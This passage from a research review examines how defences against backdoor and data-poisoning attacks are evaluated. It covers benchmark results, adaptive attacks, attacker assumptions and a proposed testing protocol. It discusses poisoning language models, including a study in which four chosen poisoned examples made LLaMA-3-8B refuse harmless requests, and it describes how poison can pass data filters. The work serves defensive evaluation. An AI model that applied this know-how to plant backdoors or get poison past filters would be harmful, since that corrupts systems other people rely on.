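The attacks were often old. The two most common, BadNets and Blended, date from 2017, and the newest of the five most common is from 2021. BadNets, which stamps a patch on a picture, and Blended, which mixes in a faint second image, are both dirty-label attacks. Researchers rarely tested clean-label attacks, and only nine of the 183 papers measured how well the attack was hidden.

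The review gives conflicting accounts of adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. According to its introduction, researchers "almost never" test against them, but by its own count about 58% of papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Papers that considered such an attacker may not have tested against one thoroughly, but "almost never" is still not a fair summary of the count.

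Only about 5% of the papers reported how long the defence took to run. Fewer than half reported accuracy on clean inputs, though a defence is useless if it makes the model inaccurate. Most did not discuss what happens when the defence runs on a model with no backdoor, which is probably the usual situation for a company that checks every model it downloads.

### What happened on harder data

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, which took over 170 days of computing. They tested 16 defences against five attacks, using four network architectures and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K). The paper sometimes gives the number as 15, but one of the 15 rows in its list of defences contains two methods, so 16 is correct.

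The table shows average results for seven of the defences when 1% of the data were poisoned. Without any attack or defence, the four networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

| Defence | Where it acts | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: attack success | ImageNet-1K: accuracy | ImageNet-1K: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | data | 12.3% | 22.7% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
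| PDB | training | 64.8% | 36.7% | – | – |
| Trap and Replace | training | 55.2% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Spectral Signatures | training | 57.9% | 63.5% | 16.0% | 84.6% |
| NAD | finished model | 64.5% | 33.2% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | finished model | 40.2% | 24.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| BadExpert | finished model | 82.1% | 73.9% | 76.8% | 57.3% |

On MNIST, NAD and PDB kept accuracy above 90% and attack success below 20%. On ImageNet-1K, NAD reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing, and PDB produced no usable results. Only Metasift worked well on ImageNet-1K, but it ruined the networks trained on CIFAR-100. A ranking of the defences on one dataset would therefore have been a poor guide to their performance on the others.

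The attack success rates are misleading without the accuracies. I-BAU nearly eliminated successful attacks on ImageNet-1K, but it left the network hardly able to recognise anything. With NAD, the attack success rate was 50% both with and without poison, so it is not a sign of a working backdoor. A ruined network probably gives every picture the same label, which counts as a success whenever that label is the attacker's.

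Even on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 data, 11 of the 13 defences with results lowered average accuracy, by 8 to 76 percentage points. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences. Three defences, including PDB, could not always finish within ten hours.

These results are probably too harsh on the defences in one respect, because Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that tuning might have improved several of them. But the tests were also easy, because the researchers applied the same five existing attacks to every defence instead of adapting an attack to each. The only clean-label attack, Narcissus, succeeded less than 2% of the time on MNIST and ImageNet-1K even without a defence. On ImageNet-1K, poisoning every picture in one class alters only about 0.1% of the data. Only the CIFAR-100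 experiments therefore tested defences against a clean-label attack that worked, and in those experiments the defences that stopped Narcissus most completely also cut accuracy to below 10%.

To address these failures, Abad and colleagues mainly recommend that researchers choose datasets, networks and attacks that differ from one another, rather than just using more of them, and include both simple and adaptive attacks. Researchers should also publish their code, repeat each experiment and report the spread of results, the running time and the effect on a clean model. If they tune their own defence, they should put the same effort into tuning its competitors. Abad and colleagues also want a public list of baseline results, so that new papers do not have to repeat old experiments. They note that an existing common benchmark, BackdoorBench, covers only 12 defences and a limited range of attackers.

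Average accuracy can also hide damage. If a repair raises accuracy by one percentage point on each of nine classes and lowers it by nine points on the tenth, the average stays the same. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) therefore compares accuracy on each class before and after the repair, and argues that researchers have paid too little attention to such losses.

The experiments covered only images, but there is similar doubt about language models. Yan, Mo and colleagues note in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that detectors identify poisoned models accurately on standard benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether the detectors would recognise backdoors that the benchmarks don't include.

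### Why weak attacks flatter a defence

If an attack rarely works, almost any defence will appear to stop it. Ordinary data augmentation defeated the clean-label backdoor in Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, so a defence tested alongside augmentation could seem perfect without doing anything. A paper therefore has to report how often the attack succeeds without the defence.

An attack can also be strong in general but badly suited to the defence. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested defences that remove anomalous data. Many earlier attacks had been designed without any defence in mind, and these failed against the defences tested. Koh and colleagues then designed three attacks to evade them. With 3% poison, the error rate of a spam filter rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a model that judges film reviews rose from 12%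 to 29%. Tests with only the earlier attacks would have made the defences look reliable. A February 2026 study also found data-level filtering insufficient against one kind of poison.

Researchers on evasion attacks reached the same conclusion at about the same time. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) recounts that a 2018 study showed a whole family of defences appeared strong because of faulty testing, and that by 2020 the field required defences to be tested against adaptive attacks.

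Even when a test uses a suitable type of attack, its particular poison may be unusually weak. Experimenters often choose at random which examples to poison. *Pick Your Poison* compares many choices of examples in three backdoor tests on LLaMA-3-8B, keeping the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same within each test. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%, depending only on which examples were poisoned.

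In one small test, four poisoned examples were mixed with 200 clean ones to make a model refuse harmless requests. Random sets of four succeeded 4% of the time on average, and the best of 1,500 random sets succeeded 39% of the time. A set chosen with a program that had learned from earlier trials succeeded 72% of the time. A developer who tried a few random sets would have concluded that four examples posed little danger, and would have had almost no successful attacks to test a defence against.

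The 72% is closer to a worst case than to what an outsider could expect. The attacker needed 1,500 trial fine-tunings with the victim's model and clean data, and sets chosen this way failed to beat random ones on some other models. Doubling the clean data reduced attack success to zero under one training method, but some runs with the more common method still reached 71%. The study shows that testing with random poison understates the danger to an undefended model. It did not test any defences, so it does not show how much less protection a given defence would provide against chosen poison.

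Proofs avoid this problem because they cover every attack within the budget. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cites this as a reason to pursue them, even though Schwarzschild and colleagues had shown how much published attacks depend on their settings. Future attacks may be stronger, and a defence that stops current attacks might not stop them.

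A test can also make a defence look better than it is by giving the defender too much help. Many of the methods that Abad and colleagues reviewed need clean training data, extra trained models or examples of the poison itself. A company cannot collect examples of an unknown attack in advance. Stronger attacks would not necessarily expose this kind of error. *0%, 45%, or 99%* describes a filter for language models that was tested repeatedly against the same attack. Its benefit was statistically significant in three of four tests or in none of them, depending only on what text the filter could read.

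### A defence that reported its weaker result

Thota and Nilizadeh tested their defences against attackers who knew how the defences worked. Besides their check for finished models, they have a method for cleaning fine-tuning data. It estimates how much each example changed the model's behaviour on clean documents and treats the most influential 20% as suspects. It then checks whether the suspect summaries reverse the tone of the document, add abuse, change facts or introduce social bias. Finally, it adjusts the model's weights to raise the loss on examples that fail a check, so that the model unlearns them.

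The first step assumes that effective poison has unusually high influence. In one adaptive attack, the poison was therefore spread evenly across high, medium and low influence. In another, it combined all four kinds of manipulation. These are the results for datasets with 10% poison, averaged over nine models and six collections of documents:

| Attack | Flagged examples that were poison (precision) | Poison that was flagged (recall) |
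|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.2% | 90.4% |
| Spread across influence levels | 84.6% | 73.8% |
| Mixed manipulations | 87.3% | 85.9% |

In a dataset with 1,000 poisoned examples, the fall in recall from 90.4% to 73.8% means the method misses 262 of them instead of 96. Thota and Nilizadeh report this and give the reason, so a developer can see which assumption failed and how much recall fell as a result. The check on finished models was less affected. Its average score for poisoned models fell from 8.5 to 8.1, still above the threshold of 7.5.

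Other parts of the evaluation are less convincing. The four checks test for the same four manipulations used in the attacks, so the results may not apply to poison with a different aim. The recall figures also seem too high. For one model, only 86% of the poison that reversed a document's tone was among the most influential 20%, yet the reported recall was 93%. Recall could exceed 86% only if the calculation left out poison that the first step missed. If so, the true recall there was about 80%, and spreading the poison across influence levels probably did more damage than the table shows.

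The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how well unlearning works under adaptive attack. In its introduction, the share of poisoned behaviour removed falls from 85.3% to between 78% and 82%, but in its detailed results the share falls only from 90.5% to 89.2% in the worse case.

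## What would a sound evaluation require?

The result of any test depends on which attacker the experimenter assumes, and researchers disagree about which attacker that should be. Some want to simulate the attackers a system is likely to face, who have limited money, access and knowledge. Others want to assume the most capable attacker possible, since a system that withstands that attacker should withstand weaker ones.

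### The argument for likely attackers

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers choose the easiest method that works, which is seldom the kind of optimisation found in research papers. They examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not classify 9,174 pages with confidence and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these and found 100 that somebody might have designed to fool the detector. The tricks were simple, such as blurring or cropping a logo, or leaving out the company's name.

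None of these pages appeared to have been made using gradient calculations, although Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove this. The sample is also limited to pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would miss a more sophisticated page that the detector classified as harmless with high confidence.

In work presented in 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues also show that researchers often measure an attacker's costs badly. In a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team of two sent 320 queries, while a contestant working alone sent 608. By query count, the usual measure, the winners' attack took less effort. But the lone contestant finished on day 12 and the winners on day 42, after watching the other teams' results. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences, 27% did not mention costs, only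 three gave a figure in dollars, and none counted people's working time.

This evidence concerns evasion, but the known campaigns against web-trained models do not need a surrogate network either. Members of r/poisonai write false stories, and Poison Fountain distributes faulty code.

### The argument for the worst case

Keeping a model secret protects it only while the secret lasts. Employees change jobs, companies describe their systems in public, and almost half of the practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed fine-tuned other people's models. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows how it works.

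Attacks also improve. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes new methods that defeated seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. In poisoning, gradient matching succeeded 26% of the time on a benchmark where no older attack had reached 3%. A company that relied on the older results would have underestimated the risk.

A lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". But a successful targeted poisoning attack barely changes overall accuracy, so the victim might never notice or report it.

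People disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. Apruzzese and colleagues reprint an online exchange in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that his company would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, who had helped to poison support vector machines in 2012, replied that the research was meant only to show that some kinds of model were insecure, not to defeat a whole commercial product. An attack at scale gives the defender many examples to learn from, whereas someone trying to get a single bag past a luggage scanner gives the defender very few.

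### Matching the attacker to the claim

The two positions are compatible if the choice of attacker depends on the claim being tested. An experimenter should give the attacker no more than real attackers have when showing that an attack is dangerous in practice, and at least as much as any plausible attacker could have when showing that a system is safe. Extra knowledge cannot hurt attackers, because they can ignore it, so an attack that works with little knowledge is also available to someone who knows more, and a defence that stops every well-informed attacker also stops those who know less.

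This holds for the best possible attack, but experiments test particular attacks, which may use their information badly. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks that make a trained image classifier give a chosen wrong label. An attack that used the classifier's confidence in its top answer mostly did worse than one that used only the label. *Pick Your Poison* reports a similar result for poisoning: poison chosen using the attacked model's own influence scores was less effective than poison chosen using another model's scores. Testing against an attacker with full knowledge therefore supports a claim of safety only if the attack uses that knowledge well.

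To support a claim of practical danger, an evaluation should assume an attacker who has modest knowledge and uses a method worth the effort. An attacker with little knowledge can still be unrealistic. Apruzzese and colleagues warn against assuming one who knows almost nothing but uses a very elaborate method when a simpler one would achieve the same goal.

A claim of safety must also assume limits on the attacker, because no model is safe from somebody who can replace its whole training set. These limits should come from rules the developer enforces, such as a cap on the data taken from any one source, rather than from the hope that nobody will find out which network or filter the developer uses. The developer can reasonably rely on a secret random seed if it is picked after data collection, because by then the attacker can no longer change the poison. One of the paper's reviewers made a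 similar distinction between defences that withstand an attacker who can only query the system and defences that work only because the attacker does not know about them.

Neither claim tells a company how much to spend on protection, which depends on how likely an attack is and how much it would cost. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with a robust one that resists attacks but makes more ordinary mistakes. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, $c_n$ the cost of an ordinary error and $c_a$ the cost of an error caused by an attacker. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model handles attacks as well as any other input. Leaving out the cost of training, the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is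 then

$$z = \frac{c_a\, p\, A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\, p}$$

The robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, assuming that the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and errors caused by an attacker do as much harm as other errors. If errors caused by an attacker do 100 times as much harm, the limit rises to about 48 points. If they do 100 times as much harm but only one input in 100,000 is an attack, the limit is about 0.1 points.

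Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models. Their formula supports this conclusion only when attacks are rare or cause little extra damage, and few companies know how often attacks occur or how much extra damage they cause. They designed the formula for evasion. In poisoning, $p$ would be the share of inputs on which the poison changes the model's answer, which depends on whether the poison reached the model.

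### Lessons from attacks on finished models

Researchers have studied black-box attacks on trained models for longer and in more detail than black-box poisoning, and have made several mistakes that a poisoning test could repeat. Suya and colleagues reviewed 164 such attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by whether the attacker can query the victim model, how much information each query returns, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data resembles the victim's training data.

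They found no attack designed for an attacker with plenty of data from a somewhat different source than the model's training data, though this may be the most realistic case. Someone attacking a medical classifier, for example, could easily get millions of ordinary photographs but not the hospital's scans.

Sorting the attacks this way also exposed unfair comparisons. One published attack, which used four surrogate networks, needed an average of 1,242 queries, while the older Square Attack, which used none, needed 2,317. When Suya and colleagues first tried to fool the victim with examples made on the same surrogates, and used Square Attack only where this failed, the average fell to 117 queries.

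Their experiments also show that stopping attacks too early can make them look weak. Researchers usually give each attack the same number of optimisation steps, even though some attacks take much longer per step. One attack succeeded less than 20% of the time after the usual 40 steps but nearly 80% of the time when it ran for longer, and the longer run still took less time than 40 steps of a slower attack. Success on the surrogate could not be used to decide when to stop, because the attack succeeded there almost immediately while its success rate on the victim kept rising.

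Testing attacks on models that are easy to fool hides differences between the attacks and exaggerates the danger. In *RobustBlack* (2024), the best black-box attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 99.95% of the time, but none of the reported attacks fooled a ResNet-50 trained to resist such attacks more than 3.56% of the time.

Another mistake is to test attacks on the network alone instead of the whole service. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2025) point out in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* that experimenters often alter an image after the software has resized it, just before it enters the network. A real attacker has to send an image file, and compression and resizing may remove part of the alteration. Some experiments used pixel values below 0 or above 255, which ordinary image files cannot contain.

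When Wu and colleagues attacked the service from outside, using 1,000 images and up to 1,000 queries per image, two of three well-known attacks did much worse than on a local model. The third succeeded only about 5% of the time in either case. They present most of the results as charts. They do not name the service, and they built a test service of their own for such experiments, so the size of the drop may not apply to commercial systems. They also call these attacks a limited practical threat because altering several images could take hours. For a single image, though, 1,000 queries would take only 8 to 33 minutes and cost about $1.

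Other attacks do work on commercial services. *S4ST* (2024) reports that altered images made on one surrogate got the attacker's chosen label from Google, Microsoft's Azure and Baidu 69.6% of the time on average, and 91.7% with several surrogates. An attack counted as successful if the label, or a close equivalent, appeared anywhere in the service's list. In a check with unaltered images, Baidu never returned the chosen labels. Wu and colleagues' experiments are therefore a good reason to test whole services, but not a reason to think they are safe.

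Knowing the processing steps can also help an attacker. In *Preprocessors Matter!*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini found that attacks were much more effective when the attacker took cropping, resizing and compression into account. A test may overstate the danger if it leaves these steps out, or understate it if it includes them but doesn't let the attacker prepare for them.

Most of these lessons apply to poisoning. Experimenters should give the attacks they compare the same surrogate models and data, run each attack until it stops improving, and pass the poison through the developer's real processing steps. Compression matters here too, since saving the training images as JPEG files almost eliminated the attack of Chen, Dutta and colleagues on photographed objects.

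The lessons about queries apply much less to poisoning. Suya and colleagues say their classification covers attacks at prediction time, not victims trained on poisoned data. The number of queries is also a poor measure of a poisoner's effort unless the victim keeps retraining. Evaluators of poisoning also have to account for random variation between training runs, which does not arise when the victim is a fixed model.

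### A protocol for poisoning

The experimenter should first state the claim and describe the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping terms such as "black-box" and stating, for each component, whether the attacker has perfect, limited or no knowledge of it and whether they can read or change it. For poisoning, the components include the public source, the crawler, the filters, the labels, the network, the training recipe and the finished model. This would prevent researchers from calling an attacker black-box without mentioning that the attacker has the complete clean training set.

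At least two or three of the victim networks should come from families not represented among the surrogates, and all victims should be trained with an ordinary recipe that includes data augmentation. Results on familiar networks can overstate how well an attack works elsewhere. Bullseye Polytope's success rate, for example, fell from 85% on a known network to 8.5% on unfamiliar ones. The attacker should also have as many surrogates as a real attacker could easily download, because using only one may make the attacker look weaker than they are.

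The attacker's surrogates, the victim's pre-training and the victim's fine-tuning should use separate data wherever a real attacker would not have the victim's data. Sharing images made Bullseye Polytope look much more transferable than it was. Separate pre-training data can help the attacker, as the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues showed, so the data should be separated to match realistic conditions, not to make the test harder.

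Experimenters should report the poisoning budget as both the number of poisoned examples and the poisoning rate, with token counts for text. They should also test the same number of poisoned examples in datasets of at least two sizes.

Before running any attack, the experimenter should use clean models to select a random group, an easy group and a hard group of targets. An average over random targets alone would hide how much the groups differ. Each target needs its own poison, and the error bars should reflect the number of targets, not the number of retrainings. Even if all of 100 independent attacks fail, a safety claim remains uncertain because the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row.

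Clean models trained in the same way provide the no-attack baseline. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), four commercial image-labelling services recognised an average of 60% of unaltered images, and one attack reduced this to 23%. Counting every wrong answer as a success would give the attack a 77% success rate, although it lowered accuracy by only 37 percentage points.

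The experimenter can correct for this by subtracting the clean model's errors or by leaving out the inputs that model already gets wrong. *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on a finished decision-making model, leaves them out. It also repeats clean questions to measure how often the model gives a wrong answer by chance, which happened in 4 of 2,388 calls. For poisoning, the equivalent is to train several clean models with different seeds and count how often they give the target the attacker's label.

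To support a claim about web data, the experimenter should run the poison through a private copy of the collection process, as Graf and colleagues did with HALFLIFE, and test the model again after its later training. Most published experiments start with the poison already in the training set and stop once the model has been trained on it.

Anyone claiming that a defence is effective should also test it against an attacker who knows how it works and has the same budget, and report how often the attack succeeds without the defence. Anyone claiming that an attack is dangerous should check whether ordinary precautions, such as removing duplicates, already stop it. Apruzzese and colleagues note that nobody will launch an attack that simple rules can stop.

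Finally, the paper should report the burden on each side. The attacker needs computing, accounts or websites, and days of skilled work. The defender needs computing, loses some accuracy and spends time on false alarms. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating labour from the time it took to write the attack's code, though they admit this is imperfect. Publishing the code lets others check these estimates and the results. About half of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed published their code, compared with about 80% of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed.

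### How existing benchmarks compare

Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark meets more of these requirements than most tests of image poisoning. It uses victim models unfamiliar to the attacker, ordinary training, separate pre-training data and 100 fixed combinations of target and poison images. But its main tests use only one poisoning rate and one surrogate model, and its leaderboard does not subtract the errors that clean models make. It does not cover data collection, later training or adaptive attacks on defences.

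BackdoorBench, which Abad and colleagues considered too narrow, is meant to compare defences under the same conditions. It runs a fixed set of image backdoors against a fixed set of defences, so it can show that a new defence does worse than an old one, but not that a defence will withstand an attack designed to defeat it. Most of its attacks also put the trigger directly into the training images, so its results provide little evidence about whether poison made on a surrogate model would transfer.

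PoisonBench, which Tingchen Fu and colleagues released in 2024, tests language models trained on people's preferences between answers. It covers 21 models and attacks with two aims, making a model mention something the attacker has chosen and making its answers worse in a particular respect. Testing many models is a strength because a result on one may not hold for another. But the benchmark starts with the poison already in the preference data, so it measures the effect of poisoned examples and not how likely an attacker is to get them into the data.

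These benchmarks could share a reporting format, but combining their results into a single score would be a mistake. An attacker who uploads a preference dataset faces different obstacles from one who posts altered photographs, so an average would not accurately describe either case.

### One attack from headline to estimate

Suppose an attacker wants a shopping company's image classifier to mistake one model of shoe for a rival's. The company collects 10,000 pictures from the web and fine-tunes a network on them. The attacker puts 50 altered pictures on a website. A paper about the method reports a 90% success rate, and an independent laboratory then tests it on 200 different products, making new poison for each. These numbers are invented.

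| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Known network, no augmentation, all 50 pictures in the training set | 90% |
| Known architecture, ordinary training, all 50 pictures | 60% |
| Unfamiliar networks, separate data, all 50 pictures | 30% |
| Chance that the crawler collects the website, in which case 40 of the 50 pictures pass the filters | 20% |
| Unfamiliar networks with those 40 pictures | 50 of 200 attacks (25%) |
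| Still works after the company updates the model with clean data | 30 of those 50 (60%) |
| Also works on a new photograph of the shoe | 21 of those 30 (70%) |

The 90%, 60% and 30% describe the same step under increasingly realistic conditions, so each replaces the one before. Multiplying them would count the same difficulty several times. The 25% replaces the 30% because only 40 pictures get through.

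The remaining figures do form a chain. Let $I$ mean that the poison enters the training set, $L$ that the model learns the false label, $K$ that it keeps it after the update, and $N$ that it also mislabels a new photograph. Then

$$P(I)\,P(L \mid I)\,P(K \mid I, L)\,P(N \mid I, L, K) = 0.20 \times 0.25 \times 0.60 \times 0.70 = 0.021$$

The vertical bar means "given that". The attack therefore has about a 2% chance of succeeding overall. If clean models already mistake the shoe for the rival's in 1% of new photographs, the attack raises the company's risk of that mistake to about 3%.

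The estimate is less certain than it looks. Of the 200 attacks tested with the poison already included, 21 (10.5%) passed every later stage. The standard error is about 2 percentage points, which alone gives a range of roughly 1% to 3% for the final result. The chance that the crawler collects the site is a larger source of uncertainty. If that chance could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, the final result could be from 0.5% to 4%.

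An average inclusion probability would also have been misleading. Each picture has a 16% chance of inclusion (20% of 80%), so on average 8 of the 50 get in, but in this example the actual number is always 0 or 40. If 8 pictures are too few to have an effect, an experimenter who tested the attack with 8 would conclude that it never works. Evaluators therefore need to know every possible count and the success rate at each.

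The conditions in the formula matter because the poison that passes a filter may differ from the poison the filter removes. Suppose half of all poison sets are strong, with a 10% chance of inclusion and a 50% chance of working once included. The other half are weak, with a 30% chance of inclusion, and never work. The average inclusion probability is 20% and the average success rate is 25%, which multiply to 5%. The true chance of a successful attack is only 2.5%, because the filter removes more of the strong sets.

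For the same reason, multiplying published figures from different settings would not give a sound estimate. HALFLIFE's 0.13%, the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' study and the results on how long poison lasts come from different models and kinds of poison, so their product would not describe any attack that someone could carry out.

An attack with a 2% chance of success against each company may still be worth attempting. An attacker who needs to fool only one of 20 companies would have about a 33% chance of at least one success if the outcomes were independent. The outcomes would probably not be independent, because several companies may use the same crawl, and a single crawling decision would then affect them all.

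### What it would cost

The full protocol requires a lot of computing. Testing 300 targets on three unfamiliar victims, with two dataset sizes and with and without one defence, takes 3,600 poisoned training runs. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing for just over 3,000 experiments. At that pace, 3,600 runs would take about 200 days, not counting the time needed to make the poison.

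A small laboratory could use 100 random targets, two unfamiliar victim models, one dataset size and no defence. With ten clean models per victim for the baseline, this would take 220 runs, or about 12 days at the same pace. The laboratory could save more time by studying fine-tuning instead of training from scratch, and by training only once for each target.

Running the tests in a sensible order can also save work. If a defence fails against a simple existing attack, there is no need to design an adaptive one. If a well-tuned attack fails even when the attacker knows the victim's network, testing it on unfamiliar networks is unlikely to be worthwhile.

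A laboratory that leaves out an item should narrow its claim. If it doesn't test data collection, it can report how often the attack works once the poison is in the training set, but not how likely an outsider is to succeed. Without hard and easy targets, it can report an average but not a worst case. It should keep the description of the attacker, the unfamiliar victims and the clean baseline, because they add little work and a black-box result is hard to interpret without them. Claims of safety take a lot of work to support, since they need many failed attacks and a serious attempt to defeat the defence.

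Outside researchers cannot measure some of the most important quantities because they do not know which pages a company collects or how it filters them. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that companies publish simplified diagrams of their systems and pay researchers who report weaknesses. A developer could also plant harmless marked documents in a private copy of its crawl and count how many reach the final training set. The developer would not need to know about future attacks to do this, and the count would replace the least certain number in the shoe example with a measurement.
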